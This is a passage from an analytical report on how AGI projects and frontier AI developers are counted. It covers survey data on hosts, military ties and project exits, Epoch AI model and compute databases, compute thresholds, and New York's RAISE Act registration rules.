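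Fitzgerald and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that their data do not show intense competition over AGI, and this is easier to accept for 2020. Five projects were led from China, the same number as in 2017, and none was larger than medium-sized. Baidu had claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI, but AGI no longer seemed to be a major theme there. Tencent's website did not mention AGI as a research interest. However, these findings come only from an English-language search that year, and later counts of Chinese models give a very different impression of the country's position.

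The researchers write that China was a partner on four projects, "a decrease from 3". The individual entries confirm the figure of four, so "decrease" is presumably the mistake. Even a rise from three to four might not reflect a new partnership, because it could come from moving SingularityNET's lead to the Netherlands and recording China as a partner instead.

### Universities, companies and governments

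The next table lists the institutions that hosted the projects. The columns add up to more than the number of projects because some projects had two types of host.

| Institution | Original 2017 list, recoded | 2017 recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
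| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |

In 2020, four projects were each hosted by two types of institution. Soar was based at a university and a private company, and FLOWERS at a French public college and a government research institute. OpenAI and SingularityNET each combined a nonprofit with a private company. "Public corporation" here means a company with publicly traded shares, such as Google or Baidu.

On Baum's list, universities hosted almost twice as many projects as private companies. By 2020, private companies hosted 39 projects and universities hosted 15. Most of that reversal comes from searching new sources, since the recount for 2017 already has 32 projects at private companies and 21 at universities. Of the 39 projects that Baum had not listed, 29 were at private companies, including all 14 that came from Crunchbase.

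The like-for-like change is smaller, with seven more projects at a private company and six fewer at a university. Two of the seven appear to be existing nonprofits that had added a for-profit arm. OpenAI, for example, set one up in 2019 to raise money.

The decline in university projects looks more solid, because individual cases explain it. Seven of the 13 projects that ended were at universities, according to the affiliations in the list. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to project leaders leaving. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee had gone to industry, Pat Langley had moved from Stanford to Auckland, and Stuart Shapiro of the State University of New York at Buffalo had retired. But Claes Strannegård had moved from one AGI project to another at the same Swedish university, so the count fell by one even though he continued similar work. Fitzgerald and colleagues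 expected further losses as other senior academics retired.

They considered two explanations for the growth in companies. One is that long-term work on AGI had begun to yield short-term profits, which would draw in more investors and make companies less willing to accept restrictions. The other is that AGI companies grew along with interest in AI of every kind. They could not distinguish between the two because they did not collect data on revenues. Either way, they concluded that corporate governance had become more important, and that university review boards would have less of the field to oversee than Baum had thought.

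Governments hosted only three projects: FLOWERS and the two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fitzgerald and colleagues say this count understates government involvement, because many other projects received public money. The largest example is the Human Brain Project, which they coded as academic because a Swiss university led it. Its main backer was a government body, the European Commission, which had committed about $1 billion over ten years. The project was one of the four largest, but it was for neuroscience and brain simulation, so the funding was hardly a bid for a strategic lead in AGI.

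The coding also makes China look more state-run than the United States. It counts public universities as academic but the Chinese Academy of Sciences as government, though the researchers themselves describe the academy as heavily academic. An American university laboratory with defence funding and a Chinese academy institute with state funding might do much the same research but be classified differently.

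### Military connections

Nine of the 72 projects had a known military connection, seven of them led from the United States and two from China.

- ACT-R, CLARION, Leabra and Sigma, all at American universities, had received research money from the US Navy, and all but ACT-R had also received money from the US Army.
- LIDA, at the University of Memphis, had grown out of a program that the Navy used to assign people to jobs.
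- Soar's spin-off company, SoarTech, advertised military applications and counted Air Force, Army and Navy laboratories among its customers.
- Cyc's company had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military.
- The China Brain Project had a partnership with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and researchers from the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence had written a paper with that academy.

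Most of this work was basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues identify Cyc and Soar as the main exceptions and describe their applications as largely tactical, meaning that they improve existing military capacity incrementally. None of the nine projects was larger than medium-sized. Eight had a stated intellectualist goal, which Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret as a sign that the scientists and their universities set the projects' direction, rather than the armed forces that helped fund them.

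The researchers counted any military link, so one co-written paper was enough for a military connection, though it would rarely have been enough for a partner country. For ACT-R, they cited military laboratories from a list of 110 collaborators that they had considered too out of date to show partnerships. They did not count a parent company's defence business. Google had extensive US defence contracts, but these seemed unrelated to DeepMind, so they coded DeepMind as "unspecified". This makes university groups, which thank their funders in print, more likely to appear as having military connections than laboratories inside large companies.

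The number of connected projects fell from ten in 2017 to nine in 2020. The report's 2017 list has only nine because it omits Cyc. Ten is the correct figure, since three connected projects had ended by 2020 and the two Chinese projects had gained connections, leaving nine. One of the three that ended, DSO-CA, was based in Singapore's main defence research agency and stopped when its leader left. No project on the 2020 list was based in a military organisation.

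Only two projects were coded "no" for military connections. The Human Brain Project's European funding restricted it to civil purposes, and the leader of AERA had publicly criticised military AI. The remaining 61 are unspecified. The researchers think many of these probably had no military connection but could not confirm it.

Fitzgerald and colleagues infer from the public record that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they allow that one could be doing so in secret. The record is reasonably good evidence about open research, where even a defence agency had once been visible, but very poor evidence about classified work. A government that hoped to gain a decisive advantage from AGI would have strong reason to hide the effort, so a search of websites and published acknowledgements would probably miss it. The researchers also mention two programmes at DARPA,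 the US military's advanced research agency, on brain-like computer chips and autonomous systems. Neither programme's public description mentions AGI, but the researchers thought both might be early steps towards it.

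## What became of the listed projects, and who has entered since

Because the surveys list every project by name, anyone can check later which ones survived. Fitzgerald and colleagues were the first to check, and found that 13 of the 70 projects active in 2017 had ended by 2020. Since then, some of the best-known projects have closed or changed hands. Several companies that were not on the list, or did not yet exist, have said they want to build AGI.

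### How 13 projects ended

Six of the 13 projects stopped when their leaders moved or retired: Alice in Wonderland, DeSTIN, DSO-CA, Icarus, MicroPsi and SNePS. MicroPsi's leader, Joscha Bach, left Harvard for the AI Foundation.

In 2017, Microsoft bought Maluuba, a Montréal company that hoped to reach AGI through machines that could read and converse. Microsoft later dissolved the company and made it part of Microsoft Research AI, which has its own entry on the 2020 list. This removed one project from the list, although much of the work may have continued.

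The remaining six (AIDEUS, BasicAI, MLECOG, Real AI, SiMA and VICTOR) stopped showing signs of activity. AIDEUS might belong with the departures, because one of its two leaders, Alexey Potapov, had become an adviser to SingularityNET. These causes are partly guesswork, because Fitzgerald and colleagues give "apparent inactivity" as the reason for 11 of the 12 ended projects on Baum's list, sometimes noting that the leader had left. Only Maluuba has a documented closure.

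### Exit rates, and the projects nobody found

Of Baum's 45 projects, 12 (27%) had ended by 2020, compared with one of the 25 found afterwards (4%). If the 13 projects that ended had been a random selection from all 70, the chance that at most one would be among those 25 would be about 1 in 60.

Part of the gap arises because universities hosted 20 of Baum's 45 projects but only one of those found later. Seven of Baum's 20 university projects ended (35%), compared with five of the other 25 (20%). Without university projects, the gap is five of 25 against one of 24, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten.

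The rest is probably because dead projects are hard to find. If a start-up was active in 2017 but closed in 2018, then by 2020 its web address may have lapsed and its former staff may have rewritten their LinkedIn pages. BasicAI, the only dead project the later search found, had no working website, and most of its entry relies on old copies in the Internet Archive. Those copies are easy to retrieve only if the researcher already knows the address.

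Defunct university projects are easier to find than failed companies, because they leave papers behind and technical reviews list them. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded 40 inactive AGI projects, including 12 from Baum's list, and most were academic. One of them, CHREST, had run from 1992 to 2012. Fitzgerald and colleagues had no similar literature for finding failed companies.

Fitzgerald and colleagues reply that Crunchbase and GitHub profiles usually outlast the projects. This is reasonable, but it applies only to the 25 new entries on the 2020 list that came from those two sites, and another 14 came from elsewhere. A surviving profile also has to show that the project was active between 2015 and 2017, which a company name and founding date alone would not do. If old profiles were a good record of dead projects, the search should probably have found more than one.

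The surveys also record exits late. Uber shut its AI Labs in 2020, and Brain2Bot, a company in Reno, Nevada, ran from 2015 to 2019. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted both as active in 2020 under their three-year rule. Counting them as exits would raise the rates to 13 of 45 (29%) and two of 25 (8%).

### Ten projects followed to the present

If exits had continued at the same pace, about 39 to 48 of the 72 projects would still be active in 2026. The lower figure is based on the exit rate for Baum's list, and the higher one on the rate for all 70 projects. Neither estimate is reliable, because the money and attention going into AI have changed so much since 2020.

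The table shows what became of ten of the projects, most of them well known. It is not a new census, and it includes none of the 30 smallest projects, which were the most likely to disappear.

| Project | Outcome | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber AI Labs | Closed | 2020 | Uber shut it during the pandemic |
| Vicarious | Bought | 2022 | Alphabet, Google's parent company, took it over |
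| DeepMind | Merged | April 2023 | Google combined it with Google Brain |
| Human Brain Project | Closed | September 2023 | Its ten-year programme ended |
| HTM | Redirected | 2024 | Numenta began a successor, the Thousand Brains Project |
| Sanctuary AI | Redirected | June 2026 | It turned to existing industrial robots |
| OpenAI | Continuing | October 2025 | It changed its legal structure |
| Cyc | Continuing | August 2023 | Its founder, Doug Lenat, died |
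| GoodAI | Continuing | 2024 | It was putting AI characters into a video game |
| SingularityNET | Continuing | 2024 | It joined an alliance with two other groups |

The biggest projects were stable between 2017 and 2020 but changed a great deal afterwards. Six projects on the 2020 list were medium-large or large. By the end of 2024, three of them, Vicarious, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, had ended as separate projects, and a fourth, DeepMind, had merged. The closures of the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, both in Lausanne, are poor evidence of a retreat from AGI. Both were brain-simulation projects, and the Human Brain Project ended on schedule after ten years of European funding that began in 2013.

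Google announced in April 2023 that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023). Only DeepMind had been on the 2020 list of AGI projects, and a coder would now find it hard to say how much of the combined laboratory's work counts as AGI. The laboratory still aimed at AGI after the merger. In a note to staff published the same day (Google DeepMind, 2023), its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote of the potential of "AI - and ultimately AGI" to transform society.

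Google and its parent company, Alphabet, also took in people from two other projects in the table. Intrinsic, Alphabet's industrial robotics company, bought Vicarious, and some of Vicarious's researchers went to DeepMind. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Uber AI Labs, moved to Google Brain. Counting by project would give three outcomes, although some of the people ended up in the same laboratory.

OpenAI still has both a nonprofit and a company, so a coder would probably give it the same two institution types as in 2020, but those types don't show how its ownership has changed. In 2020 the nonprofit owned the company. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, the nonprofit foundation now owns about a quarter of the shares in a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders.

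OpenAI's classification as active on safety is now less certain too. Fitzgerald and colleagues classified it that way partly because its mission included safe AGI. Mint reports that the mission statement on OpenAI's tax form for 2024 no longer included the word "safely". OpenAI (2026) gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which still qualifies it for the list. Neither statement is good evidence of how much safety work OpenAI does, so a new survey would need to examine the work itself.

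Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company, has moved furthest from its original description. Its founders set out in 2018 to build "synths", synthetic humans indistinguishable from real ones. In June 2026 Sanctuary AI announced that it would put its AI on existing industrial robots instead of waiting for humanoid robots to reach the mass market. Its main evidence was a factory task in which its system plugged a flexible wire into a moving target, succeeding more than 99.5% of the time at 2.54 seconds per cycle. Two co-founders had already left. BetaKit's *Robotics startup Sanctuary AI appoints former MDA exec as CEO* says that Suzanne Gildert left in 2024 and the company reportedly ousted Geordie Rose that November, then laid off about 30 people. The company still talks about general-purpose systems, so "redirected" fits better than "closed", but a strict coder would want a recent statement about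 AGI before counting it again.

The other four projects kept going in some form. Cyc continued after Lenat's death, unlike the university projects that stopped when their leaders left, probably because it belonged to a company with paying customers. SingularityNET combined its digital currency with those of two other groups in 2024, under the name Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, but the organisations stayed separate, so SingularityNET would still count as one project. Numenta later turned the Thousand Brains Project into an independent nonprofit. A coder would have to decide whether this is HTM under a new name or a new entrant.

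### Who would qualify now

Under the 2020 rule, a group that works only on deep learning counts if it says it is trying to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Most of the large developers that have appeared since 2020 are deep-learning companies, so a new survey would depend heavily on what they say about their goals.

Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* names eight companies that he says have explicitly stated that they intend to develop AGI, though the list is partial. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and some of the statements come from a survey the institute ran in 2024. The page has no date, but the models it mentions are from about early 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook, through its CommAI project) were also on the 2020 list. The other five are Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI.

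Two of those five are easy to classify. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, said its overarching goal was "to build a good AGI". Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek the same year, said its goal was to "explore the essence of AGI". Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, would probably qualify too, because a newspaper reported that it saw video generation as a route to AGI. But it dates from 2019, so either the 2020 search missed it or it declared its aim later.

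**Anthropic** is the hardest case, because it is a leading developer whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI. He writes about "powerful AI", which Aguirre takes to mean a system that many people would agree is equivalent to AGI. But Aguirre notes that Amodei did not explicitly say he wants to build it, so it is odd to find Anthropic on a list of companies that have explicitly stated their intention. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, quoted in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI". A coder who applied the deep-learning rule literally would leave Anthropic out. The survey's general definition also covers research towards something that people consider to be AGI. Including Anthropic is the more sensible choice, but it means relying on other people's reading of what the company is doing.

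The same problem would arise for Google DeepMind if a coder looked only at its mission statement, which Lévesque quotes as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". It is on the list because of Hassabis's statements.

The 2020 search found no AGI project at Alibaba or Amazon. Alibaba then had five laboratories working on narrow AI, for uses such as speech, vision and city management. In September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Amazon's only recorded link to AGI in 2020 was a donation of computing resources to OpenAI. In December 2024 it announced a laboratory in San Francisco with AGI in its name. Both companies would now qualify, but counting them as entrants would record a change in what existing companies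 said and worked on.

**Safe Superintelligence.** Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded this company with two partners in June 2024 and named it for its aim. It has published very little research. Fitzgerald and colleagues left 39 projects out of their total because they could find little or no AGI work behind the label. The same treatment would exclude Safe Superintelligence, which has a great deal of money and well-known researchers. Its funding and its founders' records are better evidence of real work than most of those 39 could offer, but the written rules do not explain how to weigh such evidence.

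Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company says it wants to build superintelligence, so it would qualify. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati launched in 2025, said it wanted AI systems to be more customisable and more generally capable, which describes generality without quite claiming AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, prefers the phrase "advanced machine intelligence" and named his start-up after it. A coder who searched only for "AGI" and "superintelligence" could miss Thinking Machines Lab and LeCun's company.

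The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and China's science ministry, perhaps too late to be included in that year's search. Its task is to build general agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, so it clearly qualifies as an AGI project, and it would add to the very small number run by governments. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argues that AGI has become an explicit goal of Chinese national policy. Its evidence is strongest for local programmes, such as a 2023 Beijing plan for "exploring new paths toward AGI". The passages it quotes from the national plan of August 2025 are about AI agents and large models, so reading them as a commitment to AGI takes some interpretation.

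The local programmes could also add too many names to a list. More than 120 companies entered a "general artificial intelligence" competition in Inner Mongolia in 2023, and more than 300 teams took part in another in Anhui. Many were probably applying existing models to particular industries. Counting them all would raise the total far above 72 and make it much less useful. The survey's requirement for evidence of AGI work, though awkward to apply to Safe Superintelligence, would help exclude such entrants.

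Companies have more reason to say they are pursuing AGI than they did in 2020, because the claim can attract money and staff. A new list based on self-declaration could therefore grow even if the number of groups doing comparable research stayed the same. It could also miss some serious developers that avoid the term. A fair comparison with 2020 would need to judge companies by the same evidence whether or not they use the term.

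### When a start-up's leaders leave but the company stays

Microsoft's purchase of Maluuba left a clear record because Microsoft then dissolved the company. Three well-known start-ups went through a different kind of deal in 2024. In these deals, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and many of its researchers, and pays to license its technology. The start-up can pass some of the payment on to its investors. It keeps its name and legal existence, and the remaining staff continue under new leadership.

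Microsoft made a deal with Inflection in March 2024, hiring two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. In June Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, and part of his team. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August, rehiring its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

A list of companies records these deals badly. All three start-ups continued to operate, so under the 2020 rule each would count as active in 2026 if it had published any update in 2024 or later. The list would show no exit or acquisition, even though each company had lost the people who set its direction. By contrast, when Itamar Arel left the University of Tennessee, his project, DeSTIN, stopped producing updates and dropped off the list.

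Adept is the clearest example, because it had said it was building general intelligence, and Luan went on to lead Amazon's new AGI laboratory. A list of companies would show Adept continuing and Amazon starting from nothing, although part of Adept's team had moved to Amazon. Inflection might never have been on the list, because it promoted a personal assistant and did not present itself as an AGI company. In that case, the list would not show what Microsoft gained from Inflection.

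Ownership records would not show that people and technology had moved from the start-ups to the large companies, since the large companies did not buy the start-ups. Britain's competition regulator looked at what had moved and decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, though it allowed the deal. A new survey could likewise record when a project's leaders, researchers or technology moved and where they went, separately from whether the company still exists.

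## Counts drawn from model databases and training compute

Researchers can count AI models without deciding whether the developers are aiming at AGI. They only need to know that someone trained a model and announced it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of such models, and Stanford University's yearly AI Index and the website Our World in Data take figures from it.

### How a model gets into Epoch AI's database

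Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires a model to be reliably documented, to involve learning, and to have actually been trained. These conditions alone would remove some of the projects on the 2020 survey's list. Nobody has trained AIXI, since no computer could run it, and Cyc might fail the learning condition because it is mainly a store of knowledge.

Epoch AI calls a model notable if it passes at least one of these tests:

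- More than 5,000 citations.
- A training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than a million users a month.
- The best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark (a standard test).
- Historical significance.

Staff can also add models that they judge to be equally notable. None of the tests concerns generality. GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, is in the database as the best system of its time at one narrow task. Epoch AI says that a paper on how performance at board games changes with scale does not qualify, because its models were small and were not meant to set a record. An AGI group testing a new idea on small models would probably be left out for the same reasons.

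Staff look for new models in the news, in announcements from laboratories and in benchmark results. They try to add the most prominent ones within days, but others can take months. Epoch AI's *Records* describes a copy of the database with 3,731 models, of which 1,128 meet a notability test.

### Estimating compute that developers have not published

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Of the 3,731 models, 1,429 (38%) have a figure for it. Developers published some of these figures, and Epoch AI estimated others using the methods in its *Estimation*.

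The preferred method is to count operations from the model's design. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes about two operations to process the text and four more to learn from it. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

The second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time and each chip's top speed, then reduces the result because large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of that speed.

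Both methods can be applied to Meta's Llama 2-70B, which is well documented. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported about 1.7 million chip-hours, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The two estimates are within 10% of each other.

When a developer publishes neither design nor hardware details, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute they know, and find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. They tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fitting in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than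 four times too high.

Epoch AI grades its figures as confident, likely or speculative. With 90% confidence, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate (confident), 10 (likely) or 31 (speculative). Its guide to estimation gives the GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative one, because it depends on second-hand reports. Taken literally, this grade puts the true value for GPT-4, estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between about 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

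### The AI Index figures for 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 models in the breakdown by sector. Five were collaborations between industry and universities, and one came from academia alone.

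OpenAI had the largest number of notable models, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Anthropic had seven and xAI five. If none of their models was a joint effort, the top three companies produced 44% of the total.

Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is "not a census of all AI models", since Epoch AI's staff choose the entries by hand. This matters most where the counts are small. South Korea's third place, for example, depends on a single company, LG AI Research, which is credited with four models. Stanford HAI also reports that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, but its chart of release types shows a fall of only three, from 98 to 95. Stanford HAI copied the data on 12 February 2026, and models that Epoch AI added later could easily reverse that fall.

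The AI Index credits a model to every country where one of its authors has an institutional affiliation, so the national figures can add up to more than the number of models. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) can also count a model for more than one country if its authors work at several institutions, according to one of its notes, although another note refers to the location of the primary organisation.

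The rule also depends on where an institution is considered to be based. The AI Index counts DeepMind's work as Google's in its figures for organisations. Google had 12 notable models and the United Kingdom had one, so at most one of Google's models counted as British, although DeepMind is based in London. The 2020 survey counted DeepMind as British.

### What models and projects each leave out

China led five of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey (7%), but produced 30 of the AI Index's notable models in 2025, a little under a third. Universities hosted 15 of the projects, but produced only one notable model without an industrial partner. These differences partly reflect five years of change, but they also arise because the surveys count projects and the AI Index counts models. A university group can run an AGI project with a few researchers and no large model, while a company can release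 many models without declaring an interest in AGI.

The survey counts OpenAI no more heavily than a hobbyist, whereas OpenAI accounts for a fifth of the models in the AI Index. That share better reflects its importance, but the number of releases is still a poor measure of an organisation's size or ability. Alibaba, a Chinese company, had more notable models than Anthropic in 2025, yet Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 came from the United States.

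A model database also misses any laboratory that has not released or documented a model. Safe Superintelligence could spend billions of dollars on research without appearing in such a database, but a survey of projects could identify it from its stated aim. The two methods miss different organisations, so a policymaker looking for developers would do better to combine the lists than to choose the longer one.

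### How the compute threshold changes the list

Counting only models trained above a compute threshold limits the list to the largest training runs, but a low threshold still gives a long list. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models from 18 countries trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and another 86 that might have passed that level. The later copy of Epoch AI's database marks 521 models as certainly or possibly above it, up from 167 in April 2024. Better searching could explain part of the increase.

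Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, though the researchers cannot rule out that they exceed it. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so the current total is almost certainly higher.

The 33 models come from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. The table shows how that list changes as the threshold rises. The rows above 10²⁵ leave out eight models for which Epoch AI gives no figure.

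| Threshold (FLOP) | Models | Developers | Developers that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 33 | 12 | |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 16 | 8 | Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Nvidia |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 5 | ByteDance, Mistral, Zhipu AI |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 2 | Google, Meta, OpenAI |

Doubling the threshold removes a third of the developers, although many of the estimates could be wrong by more than a factor of two. Three of the 12 developers are Chinese, but only American companies remain at a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last row is the least reliable, because all eight models without a figure belong to Google or OpenAI, and some of them may have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

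Some entries depend on a single judgement. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. The researchers included the model because they assumed it had used at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. The list is also cumulative, so it does not record exits. Inflection remains among the 12 developers, although Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

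The list overlaps only partly with the companies that say they want AGI. Six of the eight companies that Aguirre names are among the 12 developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek are missing, either because they trained their models with less compute or because Epoch AI could not establish how much they used. A compute threshold could therefore include the oil company Aramco but exclude DeepSeek, whose founder said its goal was AGI.

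More compute does not guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected Grok 4 lacked improved methods that other laboratories had developed.

### Forecasts of models above fixed thresholds

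*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It first projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and training time, then uses the past distribution of compute to estimate how many other models will come close to it.

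In the median scenario, the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if spending stalls and 528 if investors spend heavily.

A threshold that rises with the largest training run gives a much shorter list. In the same median scenario, 11 notable models a year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute by 2030. The definition of a "frontier model" can also move with the field, and Epoch AI's documentation gives two versions. *Data on AI Models* (2025) includes models in the top ten by training compute at release, while the guide to the database's records includes only the top five.

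None of these figures is a forecast of how many developers there will be. Only 12 developers made the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI made eight of those models. Epoch AI recommends forecasting the number of developers as a next step, because it would show how competitive the field might become. The number of models depends on how researchers count related releases. For its forecasts, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Its list of 33 has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, though the researchers think both probably build on another large model. Merging such entries would reduce the model count without changing the number of developers.

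### How close the leading developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 59 benchmarks into one score for each of 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

The leading companies had almost the same scores in late 2025. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a score of 150.3, with a range of 148.8 to 152.0, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with a range of 146.6 to 152.6. At 14 points a year, the gap is little more than a week of progress. xAI's Grok 4, which came out four months before GPT-5.1, scored 147.4, and its range overlaps both of theirs.

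Leads have also become shorter. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

Those 17 changes probably overstate how often one company overtook another. A company that releases a better model can replace its own earlier one at the top, and with scores this close, some changes may be within the margin of error. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4. Even so, no company has kept a long lead in publicly known models, and in some models of AI races this kind of closeness is a source of risk. The index does not cover models that laboratories have built but not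 released.

The gap to China is larger. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The AI Index's count of 50 models to 30 does not capture this lag because it does not measure how good each country's models are.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are also fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about seven points, but the difference is too small to establish a trend. At 14 points a year, eight points would normally take about seven months to gain, so the lag looks longer when measured in points. The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates a lag of six to seven months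 for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

A group can work close to the frontier by adapting an open-weight model, without paying for a large training run. Epoch AI does not count these adaptations separately on its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so even an accurate list of the largest training runs would omit groups doing advanced work on someone else's model.

### What happens when developers stop publishing details

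OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most compute-intensive models. Stanford HAI adds that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code.

The lack of detail affects the largest models most. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but says it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because American developers have not reported their compute. Some Chinese developers publish enough to calculate it directly. Epoch AI could estimate the compute of Huawei's Pangu Ultra from its parameters and training data, but had no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

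Benchmark scores are also becoming a weaker substitute. Epoch AI does not use them to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, which improve their scores by doing more computation while answering. Better training methods can also let a newer model reach the same score with less compute, so curves fitted to older models overestimate its training compute. A compute estimate based on benchmark scores is also not an independent check on capability. If a developer ranks near the top of both a compute list and a capability index, both rankings may come from the same benchmarks.

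Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, covering research, training and the running of finished models. Such estimates can show a developer's resources even if the developer publishes nothing about individual models, but they don't show how many large models it has trained.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish public summaries, and some have done so. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39 summaries and estimated that 20 more were missing.

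When developers disclose less, counts based on known training compute can fall even if the field isn't shrinking. In 2023, Epoch AI knew of 70 notable models that involved a new training run, but had compute figures for only 44. The number of models per year with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this is mostly due to incomplete coverage, partly because frontier developers publish fewer details, but accepts that some of the fall could be real.

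## Official registers and lists of signatories

A developer that publishes nothing about its models may still be legally required to report to a government. China, the European Union and New York have each created a register under such a requirement. Governments have also asked companies to sign voluntary commitments on AI safety, which provide further lists of companies.

In a survey, the researcher decides which projects to list. Fitzgerald and colleagues could include a project whether or not its leader wanted it listed, so their mistakes came from incomplete searches and doubtful coding. A compulsory register depends on each company recognising that it meets a legal test and then filing, so it misses companies that fall below the threshold or ignore the law. A voluntary list misses companies that refused to sign or were never invited.

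### New York's register of companies

Large frontier developers must register with New York State by 1 January 2027, when its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses two thresholds to determine who has to register. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the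 previous calendar year.

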